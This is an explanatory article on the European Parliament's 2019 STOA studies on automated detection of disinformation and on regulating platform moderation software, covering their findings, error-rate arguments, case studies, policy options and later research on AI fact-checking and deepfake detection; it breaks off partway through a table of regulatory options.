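# The European Parliament's 2019 STOA studies on disinformation and artificial intelligence

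## What are the two studies, and why did the Parliament commission them?

In March 2019 the European Parliament published two studies on the use of software against disinformation, meaning false or misleading information that people spread on purpose to cause public harm or make a profit. *Automated tackling of disinformation* (2019), by Alaphilippe, Gizikis and colleagues, covers which tools exist for detecting and containing disinformation, and how reliable they are. Three of its four authors worked at EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research organisation, so it is called "the DisinfoLab study" here. *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence* (2019), by Marsden and Meyer, examines how automated moderation by online platforms affects free expression and media pluralism, and what kind of regulation could limit those effects.

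The two studies overlap somewhat. The DisinfoLab study has a chapter on law, the Marsden and Meyer study has a section on the limits of the technology, and both end in policy options. But the DisinfoLab study is more useful for learning whether a detector of fake accounts works, and the Marsden and Meyer study for learning who hears appeals against its mistakes.

### STOA and the commissioning

Both studies come from STOA, the Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a group of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who commission outside experts to assess scientific and technical questions for their colleagues. The acronym comes from an older name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The Parliament launched STOA in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary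 technology assessment offices. The Parliament made STOA permanent in 1988, on condition that it serve all the standing committees. A 2015 rule change enlarged the panel from 15 MEPs to 24, drawn from eight committees, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) counted 27.

A project begins when a committee or a single MEP proposes one. The panel may accept the proposal, change it, merge it with another or turn it down. If it accepts, STOA's staff hire a contractor (a university, a consultancy, sometimes an individual researcher) and later invite the experts to present their results to the relevant committees. Kuljanic and Millar (2019) list disinformation among the panel's subjects in the 2014–2019 term, along with artificial intelligence, algorithms and social polarisation.

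Mihalis Kritikos of the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit managed both projects and, in a summary for the Parliament's research blog, named the MEPs who requested them. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal who sat on the panel, requested the DisinfoLab study. Isabela Adinolfi of Italy, from the Eurosceptic EFDD group, and Stelios Kouloglou of Greece, from the left-wing GUE group, requested the other.

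Kritikos doesn't record what each of them hoped to learn, but he does give a general motive in two parts, each of which roughly describes one of the studies. The first is that fact-checkers working by hand can check only a limited amount, so people had begun to promote automated recognition as the solution. The second is that "fake news" is a vague notion, so an automated system built around it could restrict legitimate speech and centralise control over what people publish.

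EU DisinfoLab carried out the first study, which Alexandre Alaphilippe, Alexis Gizikis and Clara Hanot wrote with Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield. Vesalius College in Brussels held the contract for the second, written by Chris Marsden, a professor at the University of Sussex who works on internet law, and Trisha Meyer, a media scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Ian Brown, a computer scientist, independently reviewed their text. Marsden and Meyer describe this mix of law, media studies and computer science as the bare minimum of expertise for the subject.

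The European Science-Media Hub funded both studies, which is why its name appears on their covers. *About ESMH* describes the hub as a STOA project, launched in 2017 and under the panel's political responsibility, that connects scientists with journalists and trains journalists to find trustworthy sources. The European Research Council's *Scientists, journalists, politicians and the people* (2019) described work against fake news and misinformation as a parallel task of the hub. The hub announced both studies, one by Alaphilippe and colleagues and the other by Marsden and Meyer, on 20 March 2019.

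Under the same disclaimer, both studies are background material for the Parliament's members and staff, their authors are solely responsible for the content, and the opinions in them do not represent an official position of the Parliament. Recommendations in either study are therefore expert advice that the Parliament has not endorsed by a vote. The effect of such advice is hard to establish even in principle, because, as EPTA concedes, legislation seldom quotes STOA's reports and policymakers consult many other sources on any topic.

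### From the 2016 votes to the 2019 elections

The concern that led to the studies goes back to two votes in 2016, the US presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union, which were both followed by claims of Russian interference. Marsden and Meyer cite Facebook's statement that 126 million users saw posts from Russian-backed accounts, and Twitter's count of 36,746 inauthentic accounts that automatically produced 1.4 million election-related tweets.

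These measures show exposure, not how many people changed their minds or their votes. Marsden and Meyer consider the evidence of large-scale harm in Europe inconclusive. They cite Madeleine de Cock Buning, who had chaired the European Commission's expert group on disinformation and judged that fake news had minimal direct impact in France and Italy, mostly reaching people who already believed it. Alaphilippe and colleagues treat state-backed campaigns in the American, French and Italian elections as established, but say that nobody fully understands the effect on voters.

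Marsden and Meyer's case for acting depends on whether the balance is tipping towards disinformation. If it is, they argue, doing nothing lets people's rights to information and expression erode. They add that the research doesn't yet show that this is happening.

Alaphilippe and colleagues cite a 2018 Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people across the 28 member states. Over 83% called online disinformation a threat to democracy, and at least half said they came across it every week. When asked who should stop it, 45% named journalists and only 26% named social networks. EU policy, however, concentrated on the platforms.

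It also moved quickly. Marsden and Meyer's timeline of relevant EU initiatives has thirteen entries for 2015 to 2017 and twelve for 2018 alone. Several concern illegal content rather than disinformation as such. In September 2018, for instance, the Commission proposed that platforms take down terrorist material within an hour of an official order, and the draft copyright directive pointed towards automatic filtering of uploads. When the second study was written, EU institutions were already asking companies to search for and remove content proactively, and its authors feared that this practice would spread to political speech, where illegality is much harder to determine.

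The Commission set up a High Level Expert Group specifically on disinformation in early 2018. The group reported in March and was wary of filtering, since it saw no easy way to remove disinformation without also affecting legitimate content. It preferred self-regulation, meaning rules that companies set and enforce themselves, but with a binding roadmap, performance indicators, deadlines and progress reports. Marsden and Meyer name the European elections of May 2019 in their opening lines as the immediate impetus for action at European level. The studies came out about two months before the vote.

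### The Code of Practice and its critics

The main product of the Commission's effort was the 2018 *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*. In May 2018 the Commission convened a forum made up of a working group of platforms, advertisers and advertising bodies, which was to write the code, and a Sounding Board of media, academic and civil society representatives, which was to comment on it. The code was published on 26 September 2018. Its signatories, who included Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla, recognise in the preamble "their role in contributing to solutions".

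The signatories promised, among other things, to cut off advertising revenue to those who spread disinformation, to make political advertising publicly identifiable, and to adopt clear policies on bots (accounts run by software). These promises were not legally binding. *Online platforms and the advertising industry deliver EU Code of Practice* (Ten Thije, 2019) describes the code as an agreement on voluntary measures.

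The Sounding Board (2018) rejected the finished code, finding no common approach, no meaningful commitments, no measurable objectives, and no means of monitoring or enforcing compliance. It concluded that the text was "by no means self-regulation". A European Commission notice on the first draft shows that the board had already asked for measurable indicators and for some form of redress when a company breached the code. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, pointed out that the Commission itself had called for a code with measurable objectives. Two members of the board, the European Federation of Journalists (EFJ) and the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), also publicised the rejection, in *EFJ rejects the Platforms’ so-called “Code of Practice” on disinformation* (2018) and *Disinformation* (2018).

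Marsden and Meyer report the criticism that the code set no measurable outcomes, but they also cite a more favorable view from Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor who studies news media. He saw three potentially major accomplishments in the companies' promises to mark bots clearly, to publish an annual account that a third party could review, and not to obstruct good-faith research on their platforms. The two views are compatible. The promises were new and some were specific, but without targets, a reviewer has little to check the annual account against.

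Alaphilippe and colleagues take a middle position. They call the code a good starting point, say that someone has to monitor a voluntary scheme, and regret that the expert group had so few civil society members besides journalists. They also call the whole exercise co-regulation, which usually means that rules are drawn up with industry and an independent body with legal powers applies them. The code had no such body, so Marsden and Meyer's term, self-regulation, fits it better.

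### How the authors worked

The DisinfoLab study is based on a review of existing research, journalism and policy reports, and on an online survey of people running initiatives against disinformation, open from August to October 2018. The survey drew 16 responses. The study uses them to collect experiences and complaints, but they are too few to show how common any opinion is. Respondents disagreed about whether legislation would help at all, and some feared that platforms would remove too much content to avoid liability.

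The team also compiled a list of over 55 initiatives in the member states and 15 at EU level. Of the national ones, 53% were social (media literacy, for example), 27% technological and 20% legal. The UK, France, Italy, Germany and Belgium had the most initiatives overall.

Three case studies complete the work:

- InVID, a browser plugin that helps journalists check whether a video or image is what it claims to be
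- an analysis of about 17.5 million tweets from the months before the Brexit referendum
- the tracing of #MacronLeaks, the hashtag under which Twitter users spread emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign just before the 2017 French presidential run-off

These studies largely describe methods from the viewpoint of people who work on them. Sheffield researchers carried out the Brexit analysis with journalists from BuzzFeed UK, and the authors thank the InVID project for contributing material. The studies therefore give good detail on how the methods work in practice but are weaker as an independent test of them.

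Marsden and Meyer combined a literature review with ten expert interviews and a mapping of policies and technical measures, including the content rules of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. They followed new reports up to 26 October 2018, a cut-off they needed because, by their account, new ones were appearing daily. (A footnote does cite a post by Mark Zuckerberg from mid-November.)

Marsden and Meyer's interviewees included David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, de Cock Buning, policy managers from Google and Twitter, and the head of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network. They also interviewed Renate Schroeder, who led the journalists' federation, and Monique Goyens, who led BEUC. Both organisations sat on the Sounding Board, and Marsden and Meyer spoke to them a few weeks before the board gave its verdict. They interviewed nobody from Facebook, no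 developers of detection software and no professional fact-checkers. That choice is defensible for a study of rights and regulation, but it means that their account of the tools' accuracy comes mainly from published work.

### The terms

Both teams follow the Commission's expert group in defining disinformation as false, inaccurate or misleading information that someone designed and promoted intentionally to cause public harm or for profit. Misinformation is also false, but whoever passes it on means no harm. The DisinfoLab study adds a third category from Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, malinformation, which is genuine information or opinion that people share to hurt someone, such as harassment and hate speech. The Code of Practice defines disinformation slightly more narrowly than the expert group does, since it requires the information to be "verifiably" false or misleading.

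Alaphilippe and colleagues argue strongly for these words in place of "fake news", partly because the phrase is imprecise. They cite a review of 34 academic papers which found that authors had used it for satire, parody, fabrication, manipulation, advertising and propaganda, and a rule against all of those would be absurd. They also object that politicians use the phrase for coverage they dislike, which makes it a means of restricting the press, and they mention Egypt, where new rules had led to complaints against journalists and bloggers. The Commission's expert group and a British parliamentary inquiry had also dropped the term.

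Alaphilippe and colleagues admit that the replacement terms are also difficult to apply. Misinformation and disinformation are distinguished by intent, and often neither an algorithm nor a human reader can tell what the source of a false claim intended. Two accounts can post the same false sentence when only one of them is lying. Alaphilippe and colleagues also note that, in practice, people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

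Marsden and Meyer use the term automated content recognition (ACR) for programs trained to identify suspect text, images, video or accounts, and for the use of such programs to help moderate what they find. They shorten this to "AI" and use that term for nothing broader. Moderation includes both removing an item and deprioritising it, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people or lower in a feed.

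ACR can make two kinds of error. A false positive is legitimate content, or a real person's account, that the system wrongly flags, such as a satirical article marked as a fabricated report. A false negative is disinformation that the system misses. With a given detector, a platform can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a lower threshold for flagging catches more fabrications but also more satire. The errors also harm different people, since missed disinformation reaches the audience and a false positive silences a speaker who may have done nothing wrong.

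## What did the DisinfoLab study find that software could do?

By 2019 software could speed up much of the work against disinformation, but Alaphilippe and colleagues concluded that it still made too many mistakes to be used without people checking its output. Most of the tools dealt with individual posts, images and videos, which are only one part of a disinformation campaign.

### Agents, messages and interpreters

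The DisinfoLab study analyses disinformation campaigns using Wardle and Derakhshan's framework, which has three elements. Agents create or distribute the disinformation, each with some motive. The message is the false content and any techniques that make it convincing. Interpreters receive the message and may or may not change their beliefs or behaviour as a result. An interpreter who believes the message and shares it also becomes an agent.

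A fact-check covers only the message, and only whether its claims are true. People react to whether a claim seems credible, which a campaign can influence separately. In "information laundering", for example, a group of websites or accounts republishes one another's text so that a single story appears to come from many independent sources. Someone who checks the articles one at a time can mark each of them false without noticing their common origin, and the same network can publish a new story the next day. Journalists had no easy tool for finding this kind of reuse.

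Corrections also reach few of the people who saw the original. The fifty most popular false stories that BuzzFeed identified on Facebook in 2017 attracted over 23.5 million shares, likes and comments. Articles debunking them attracted about 0.5% as many.

The framework is more of a checklist than a theory, since it doesn't predict which campaigns will succeed, but it helps locate the gaps in the tools of the time. Developers had done the most work on messages, less on agents and very little on interpreters, where researchers mostly counted retweets and replies. Those counts don't separate people who share a story because they believe it from people who share it to object.

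### What the tools did

Software could help with some steps of fact-checking. Full Fact, a British charity, and the Reporters' Lab at Duke University had tools that picked out factual claims in television transcripts and online news, then compared them with previously checked claims. Checking new claims was harder. Early research concentrated on simple statistics, such as the population of the UK, which a program can look up in a database. Even for these, the methods weren't accurate enough for practical use, and many political claims can't be reduced to a single number. Alaphilippe and colleagues therefore agree with a Reuters Institute report that the value of automation, for the time being, was in assisting human fact-checkers.

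For images and video, the tools looked for signs of tampering, read the metadata (such as the time and place recorded in a file) and searched the web for earlier copies. They did much less for memes, where research on tracing their origin and checking their truth was only beginning. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images or videos of real people, were still fairly easy to detect because they had visible imperfections. The authors didn't expect this to last, since a program that generates fakes can learn from the program that detects them.

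Rumour analysis, as the EU-funded PHEME project set it out, has four stages:

1. Detection: a classifier reads a stream of posts and marks those that contain a rumour.
2. Tracking: the system collects further posts about the same rumour.
3. Stance: a classifier labels each of those posts as supporting, denying, querying or merely commenting on the rumour.
4. Veracity: the system, or a person, decides whether the rumour is true, false or still unverified.

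The study reports that the best veracity models score around 80%, a figure from *Can Rumour Stance Alone Predict Veracity?* (Dungs, Aker and colleagues, 2018), which Bontcheva co-wrote. The figure is an F1 score for true and false rumours, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of cases it finds. The models used only the stance of each tweet and the time it was posted, so they judge a rumour by how people respond to it, without examining the claim. Because they need those responses, they can't stop a rumour at the outset. In live use, another program would also have to supply the stances, and its mistakes would carry over into the veracity predictions.

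Most bot detectors examine an account's behaviour, such as how often it posts and whether it follows many accounts while few follow it back. Others look for groups of accounts whose activity is suspiciously similar. Indiana University's free Botometer service scores how likely a Twitter account is to be a bot, but Alaphilippe and colleagues say its accuracy still needed independent evaluation. Outside researchers could use only public data, and even people often struggle to recognise a bot from that data.

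The platforms could also use IP addresses, sign-in details and email accounts, so their detectors may well have been better. Outsiders couldn't check, because the companies kept the algorithms secret. The companies published how many accounts they suspended, but not how many of those suspensions were mistakes or how many bots they missed. A high count could mean that a detector caught many bots or that it wrongly flagged many real users.

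Data access was also the obstacle survey respondents reported most often. Some called access impossible, others limited or very expensive. They wanted historical posts as well as live ones, because a post's relevance may become clear only after someone has deleted it. Respondents also complained that debunking attracts little private money, and that research tools are hard to install, may fail on large datasets and give scores without explaining them. The policy they suggested most often was media literacy, ahead of better technology.

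### How much bots mattered

There were many fake accounts. Twitter reported in 2018 that it was detecting and investigating 9.4 million suspect accounts a week. But the tweets it traced to Russian-linked automated accounts in 2016 made up only 0.74% of all tweets about the US election, and they got an even smaller share of the views.

More direct evidence comes from Vosoughi and colleagues (2018), who found that false news spread further than true news on Twitter. Bots accelerated both at the same rate, so the difference came from people, who were more likely to pass on false news.

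Alaphilippe and colleagues also cite Shao and colleagues (2018), who found that bots play a crucial part early on in helping misinformation go viral. The two findings are compatible, because bots could give many stories their initial push while human preferences determine which ones travel furthest. So suspending bots is worth doing, but a platform that removed all of them would still have a lot of disinformation. Both findings depend on telling bots from people, which outside researchers could do only imperfectly.

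### Errors at the scale of a platform

Alaphilippe and colleagues conclude that software could identify some disinformation in real time, but not reliably enough to act without human oversight. Before the Brexit referendum, people posted at most about 50 tweets a second about it, while Twitter as a whole carried about 6,000 a second. A classifier with 90% accuracy that checked every tweet would mislabel 600 a second, or roughly 52 million a day. At 80% accuracy, it would mislabel twice as many.

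Systems often run several classifiers in sequence, for example one that matches a post to a story and another that judges the story, so errors accumulate. If each of these two is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right for only 81% of posts.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors are false positives. For example, a detector might correctly classify 90% of the tweets that contain disinformation and 90% of the legitimate ones. If 1% of tweets contain disinformation, then out of 6,000 tweets it would catch 54 of the 60 that do, but it would also flag 594 legitimate ones. About eleven out of twelve flags would be false positives. The 1% is an assumption, but something similar happens whenever disinformation is rare in the material that a detector scans.

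The authors consider false positives the more serious error, because removing genuine messages amounts to censorship. They also distrust benchmark results as a guide to performance on a platform. A test dataset captures the topics and tactics of its time, and a detector gets worse as these change unless someone retrains it. They recommend giving users a robust way to appeal, and using detectors only as an aid until prolonged practical use shows that they are accurate enough.

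### The three case studies

The InVID plugin is an example of this kind of assistance. During Typhoon Mangkhut in September 2018, a video circulated that appeared to show an airliner turning a full circle at very low altitude, landing in Shenzhen and evacuating its passengers. One copy had more than 11 million views. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) used InVID to extract still frames and search the web for them, and found that the footage was older than the typhoon. A comment led AFP to an identical video from 2017, whose producer confirmed that the turn was computer-generated. The evacuation footage came from a real incident with a damaged plane.

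In this case, the software found the older copies, and the journalists worked out what they meant. The case study gives no error rate for InVID, only examples and a user count (just over 6,000 on Chrome by October 2018). It describes the tool's limits. A reverse search finds only what search engines have indexed, and copies of a fake can crowd the original out of the results. Social networks compress videos, which removes detail that forensic analysis needs. The platforms also restrict access to their data.

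The Brexit study looked back at the Sheffield team's collection of referendum tweets, which came from just over 2 million accounts. In late 2017 the team searched it for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to Russia. Working with BuzzFeed's journalists, they used retweeting patterns to find another 45 suspicious accounts that Twitter had missed and that it then suspended. They also counted posts about two disputed campaign claims: that EU membership cost the UK £350 million a week, and that leaving would cost each household £4,300 a year by 2030.

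| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Tweets by the Russian-linked accounts, including the 45 new ones | 3,200 |
| Posts by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, with retweets | 7,103 |
| Posts about the £4,300 claim | 2,404 |
| Posts about the £350 million claim | 32,755 |
| Retweets of the two main campaign accounts | over 363,000 |

The 45 new accounts tweeted in German and probably had little effect on British voters. The most successful message in the Russian-linked sample got 15 retweets. Alaphilippe and colleagues conclude that false claims by British politicians had a much greater impact than Russian accounts.

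This is well supported as a claim about attention on Twitter, though the comparison is rough. The Russian figures cover the last month before the vote, while the figures for the claims may cover a longer period, and some of the posts about the £350 million will have disputed it. Twitter's list was also incomplete, so the Russian total is a minimum. The study acknowledges that tweets can't measure the effect on votes. Even a perfect bot detector would not have stopped the £350 million claim, because politicians made it openly and real voters repeated it.

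The #MacronLeaks case is about agents. Nicolas Vanderbiest, who analyses social networks, uses a method called sourcing, which traces who is spreading content, whether or not it is true. He had prepared by extracting the audiences of outlets known for disinformation, looking for recurring accounts, and keeping a database of accounts that repeatedly took part in spreading false stories.

At 8.35 pm on 5 May 2017 someone posted links to the leaked files on the anonymous forum 4chan. Official campaigning ended at midnight, which left no time to check the documents themselves. By 11.11 pm Vanderbiest had tweeted that pro-Trump accounts and others from the American far right were spreading the hashtag, and at 11.34 he published a map that also showed French far-right activists he already knew of. Macron's press team retweeted one of his messages three minutes before midnight.

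Alaphilippe and colleagues suggest that this gave journalists enough warning to prevent a potential disaster, but they don't report measuring its effect on anyone's beliefs. Tracing a story's source also can't show that the story is false, since an account that has spread ten false stories may spread a true one next. Tracing is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, which is roughly how Alaphilippe and colleagues present it, but it is a poor basis for automatic removal.

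### The four policy options

The DisinfoLab study ends with four options for European and national policymakers.

To support research on tools, the EU would fund open-source detection work, preserve important social media content and have independent centres evaluate the platforms' own systems. The study predicts new detection methods in the short to medium term and sets the accuracy of email spam filters as the goal. It also identifies a conflict over transparency, because publishing an algorithm lets outsiders check it for bias but also helps manipulators evade it. In a short options brief, Alaphilippe and colleagues add that blockchain records of where content came from would make falsification "almost impossible". This seems too optimistic, because such a record can't verify material that nobody entered in it or show that a genuine video has an honest caption.

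**Platform accountability.** Platforms would publish how much content they remove, tell users why, and let them appeal. Automated accounts would have to be identified as automated. The authors have doubts about treating platforms as publishers, because this might push them to restrict speech. They prefer to explore a new status of "information fiduciary", which would give platforms duties of care towards users like those of doctors and lawyers. They expect accountability rules to guard against wrongful removal, provided that the law aims for transparency and doesn't try to define truthful speech.

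The proposals for journalism and campaigning standards include stronger press standards, subsidies for local reporting and at least one independent fact-checking network in each member state. The authors have modest expectations for these measures because checking a claim can take days or weeks and partisan audiences reject the mainstream media's verdicts. They also question whether fact-checking has a sustainable business model.

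To strengthen civil society and media literacy, governments would support independent advisory bodies, multidisciplinary research and education for all ages. The authors expect progress to be slow because most teaching still took place in small face-to-face sessions, and they consider older people the hardest group to reach. They want the teaching to be independent of the state so that it doesn't look like propaganda, and warn that a badly presented correction can strengthen a false belief.

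The study gives no cost or estimated effect for any of the options, so a policymaker couldn't rank them from it alone. Several of the options depend on access to the platforms' data.

### Which limits remained in 2026

Large language models have changed fact-checking more than any tool in the 2019 survey. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checkers at PolitiFact had already rated. Without outside information, standard models got F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Reasoning modes helped little. Web search greatly improved the results of OpenAI's models but didn't help Google's. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, scores rose by 233% on average, and the best model reached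 0.90.

However, those summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the search put the article on the claim being tested among its top six results 98% of the time. So the high scores mostly show that a model can match a claim to an existing fact-check, which tools could already do to some extent in 2019. They are little evidence of how well a model can judge claims that nobody has checked.

Newer evidence comes from live use on X, formerly Twitter, where Community Notes contributors propose short notes on misleading posts. X shows a note widely only if raters who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) used a language model to write notes there for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful. The advantage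 was small or absent for posts about AI-generated content.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the company's own AI writer was producing 52% of the notes shown as helpful by June 2026. A helpful note isn't necessarily accurate, but software clearly can now research and write a usable correction, which it couldn't do in 2019. People still decide which notes appear, which is close to the division of labour that Alaphilippe and colleagues recommended, though the software does much more of the work.

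Video detection has not made similar progress. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them generated or altered with AI, and compressed them as social networks do when people repost a video. With the false-positive rate at 1%, none of 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes. One leading detector's score fell from 0.93 to nearly 0.5, the level of chance, within five rounds of compression. On a sample of 22 clips, human viewers did no better than if they had called every clip fake, and AI specialists did no better than undergraduates.

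The InVID case study described the same limit, which matters more now because a newly generated video has no older copies like those that let AFP expose the Mangkhut video. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, and Liu and colleagues ran the detectors with their official settings, so training on compressed video might recover some of the loss. They recommend such training, along with watermarks that generators would add to videos at creation.

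## Why did Marsden and Meyer warn against automated moderation, and what did they propose?

Marsden and Meyer doubt that automated moderation software can recognise disinformation reliably. They also doubt that platforms should decide which political claims people may make, and this objection would remain even if the software never made a mistake. Their proposals are therefore mostly about appeals, audits and who supervises the platforms.

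### Why platforms shouldn't be the judge

Marsden and Meyer start from human rights law, which lets a state restrict expression only if a law provides for the restriction, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is necessary and the least restrictive way to achieve that aim. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits the legitimate aims to protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, and public health or morals. The list doesn't include accurate public debate, so a government that wanted to restrict a false claim would have to show that the claim threatens one of the listed interests.

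Much disinformation is also legal. European countries have laws against defamation, incitement to hatred and misleading advertising, but a false claim about the cost of EU membership, for example, usually breaks none of them. Marsden and Meyer want proof that disinformation is illegal before anyone filters or blocks it, so most political falsehoods would stay up. Making more disinformation illegal can threaten legitimate speech. David Kaye, the UN rapporteur, was concerned that Malaysia and Bangladesh had passed laws that hampered such speech by associating the opposition with disinformation.

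Software moderates disinformation less well than other content. An image of child abuse is illegal wherever it appears, so a program can compare uploads with a database of known images. But the same false sentence can be a lie in one post, a joke in another and a quotation in a fact-check. Marsden and Meyer conclude that legislators shouldn't push such judgements onto platforms.

Platforms also have incentives to remove too much. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting company isn't liable for what users post until it learns that something is illegal, and then it has to act quickly. Leaving up a doubtful post is therefore much riskier legally than removing a legitimate one. Marsden and Meyer add that companies want to show how much they remove, and that poorly paid moderators outside Europe cost far less than a lawyer who considers whether to restore a post.

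Joe McNamee, the head of European Digital Rights, told Marsden and Meyer that it suits everyone to treat an illegal post as only a breach of a company's terms of service. The company avoids liability, the person who incited violence avoids the police, and the police have fewer reports to handle, but nobody finds out whether the post broke the law.

The legal test applies most clearly to governments, so the argument is stronger against laws that require automated removal than against a platform's own rules. A platform could argue that, as a private company, it may choose what it publishes, as a newspaper does. Marsden and Meyer answer that European human rights law, unlike the First Amendment to the US Constitution, can oblige states to step in and protect people's rights. On that view, a government can't ignore private rules that determine much of what people may say online. More recently,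 De Gregorio and Pollicino, in *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation*, also treat disinformation as a question about the scope of free expression, which they call "the living core of a democratic society".

The study also covers media pluralism, meaning the range of outlets and opinions open to the public. Parliaments often responded to earlier crises over radio, television and cable by widening this range. They funded public broadcasters, licensed new ones, limited media ownership and gave publishers tax relief on postage. Some governments abused these measures, but Marsden and Meyer want legislators to consider which measures could counter disinformation without automated censorship.

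### What happens to a flagged post

The harm from a false positive depends on what the platform does next, and on whether the person affected can find out and appeal.

Filtering before upload is the hardest form of moderation to contest, because the post never appears and nobody else can notice it is missing. YouTube's Content ID, for example, compares each new video with files from copyright owners, who can block a match, track it or earn money from it. Marsden and Meyer couldn't establish how often platforms filter other material, how the software decides, or what stops it from censoring too much. They also found no sign that users could appeal.

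Marsden and Meyer prefer removal after publication, except for spam, viruses and manifestly illegal material, because the user can usually contest the removal. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter all notified users of removals and accepted appeals. Until 2018, though, Facebook heard appeals only about profiles, pages and groups. When it began accepting appeals about individual posts, it first covered those removed for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence, but not false news.

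Blocking leaves the content online but stops some people, such as users in one country, from reaching it. They can usually get round a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location. It is less certain that a block can be appealed. British Telecom introduced the Cleanfeed system in 2004 to block child abuse images. Outsiders could in theory work out which sites were on its list, and some systems derived from it allow appeals.

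Suspending an account stops its owner from posting anything, true or false. Platforms usually start with a warning or limited features, and users can appeal. But suspensions often happen in bulk. In July 2018 Google, Facebook and Twitter disabled nearly a thousand accounts allegedly run by Iranian and Russian intelligence agencies. Software has reportedly had more success with bots than with false text, so the case for automation is stronger here, but wrongly suspending a real person also does more harm than wrongly removing a post.

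Deprioritisation leaves a post online, but its author may never learn that fewer people are seeing it, and so may not know there is anything to appeal. It can also harm outlets that have published nothing false. Jon Steinberg, a public policy manager at Google, told Marsden and Meyer that the company favours "authoritative sources" such as the *New York Times*, Fox News and the *Washington Post*, although "we cannot determine the veracity of the content". When they asked about drawbacks, he conceded that this preference makes it particularly difficult for new outlets to emerge and can reduce the plurality of voices.

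Steinberg gave no figures, but he had little reason to invent a fault in his own employer's policy. The Code of Practice nevertheless committed its signatories to invest in ways to prioritise authoritative information. Marsden and Meyer would rather have platforms show readers who is behind a source.

### How good is the evidence on accuracy?

Marsden and Meyer's evidence that software makes too many mistakes is weaker than their legal argument. They write of "an enormous number of false positives" in removals but give no count, and they illustrate the difficulty with a Reddit post about software that can't tell fried chicken from labradoodles.

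Their figures for Facebook come from *The Impossible Job*, an August 2018 article in Vice. According to the company, software detected 99.5% of the terrorist-related content that it removed and 86% of the graphic violence, but only 38% of the hate speech. These percentages show how much of the removed content software found before users did, not how often the software was right. If Facebook removed 1,000 posts as terrorist content and software had found 995 of them, the figure would be 99.5% even if 300 of the posts were news reports, or if another 1,000 terrorist posts stayed online unnoticed. The 38% means that users reported most of the hate speech Facebook removed, not that software usually misjudged hate speech.

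Marsden and Meyer point out that nobody had audited these claims. But none of the categories is disinformation, so readers would learn little about the study's subject even from audited figures.

Vice also reports that Facebook wanted its human moderators to make mistakes on fewer than 1% of the posts they reviewed. They reviewed more than 10 million posts a week, so a 1% error rate would still mean about 100,000 mistakes. The human review that Marsden and Meyer ask for as a safeguard is therefore fallible too, which is a good reason for a separate appeal.

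The study's other figure is a fake-news detector's accuracy, 76%, which comes from the 2018 version of a paper. The earlier version, *Automatic Detection of Fake News* by Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), reports accuracies of up to 78%. The researchers used two small collections. One paired 240 genuine news items with 240 fakes that paid online workers wrote to imitate them, for instance by cutting the price of a games console from $299 to $99. The other contained 100 true and 100 false celebrity stories.

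The detector examined features of the writing, such as punctuation and readability, without checking any claims. The most useful features differed between the two collections. Half the items were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. Marsden and Meyer cite the work as a sign that software may never match people at this task. But one of their tables lists a press release titled "Fake News Detector Works Better than A Human" from the University of Michigan, where most of the researchers worked.

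Because disinformation is rare, most flags would be wrong even at 90% accuracy, and a much larger share would be wrong at 76%. The following calculation, which isn't in the study, again assumes that 1% of posts contain disinformation. Out of a million posts, software that correctly classifies 76% of both kinds would catch 7,600 of the 10,000 with disinformation but also flag 237,600 legitimate ones, so about 97% of its flags would be false positives. A platform could reduce that share with a stricter threshold.

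Test scores have since risen a great deal. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports 99.1% accuracy for a classifier on a widely used collection of articles, 46% of them fake. But the real and fake articles share no subject labels, which the paper lists as an indicator of leakage, meaning that the classifier may be detecting something other than whether an article is true. Even if it did equally well on the million posts above, it would flag about 5,700 legitimate posts while catching 9,900 with disinformation, so over a third of its flags would be wrong. Such a detector would considerably weaken the practical case against automation, but not the legal case, because a false claim isn't necessarily illegal.

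### The six options

Marsden and Meyer set out six ways to regulate moderation software. They concentrate on Options 1 to 3 because they consider the others least likely to happen.

| Option | How it would work | Marsden and Meyer's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Status quo | Each company applies its own rules, within existing law | Not acceptable in Europe, because it leaves fundamental rights unprotected |
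| 1. Non-audited self-regulation | Companies agree on a code and report on themselves | The least favourable option throughout |
| 2. Audited self-regulation | An independent auditor regularly checks whether companies follow their code | Flexible but unlikely to last; no satisfactory internet example without formal regulation behind it |
| 3. Formal self-regulator | A body that the EU recognises, ideally with funding separate from the industry, rules on disputes and can expel members | The best fit for a "social media council", though some companies may not comply |
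| 4. Co-regulation | A law sets the principles and an independent regulator applies them | More likely than self-regulation to guarantee human control, but state regulators often take over eventually |
| 5. Statutory regulation | A regulator licenses content providers and their moderation systems | May require direct censorship, but scores highly for electoral advertising |

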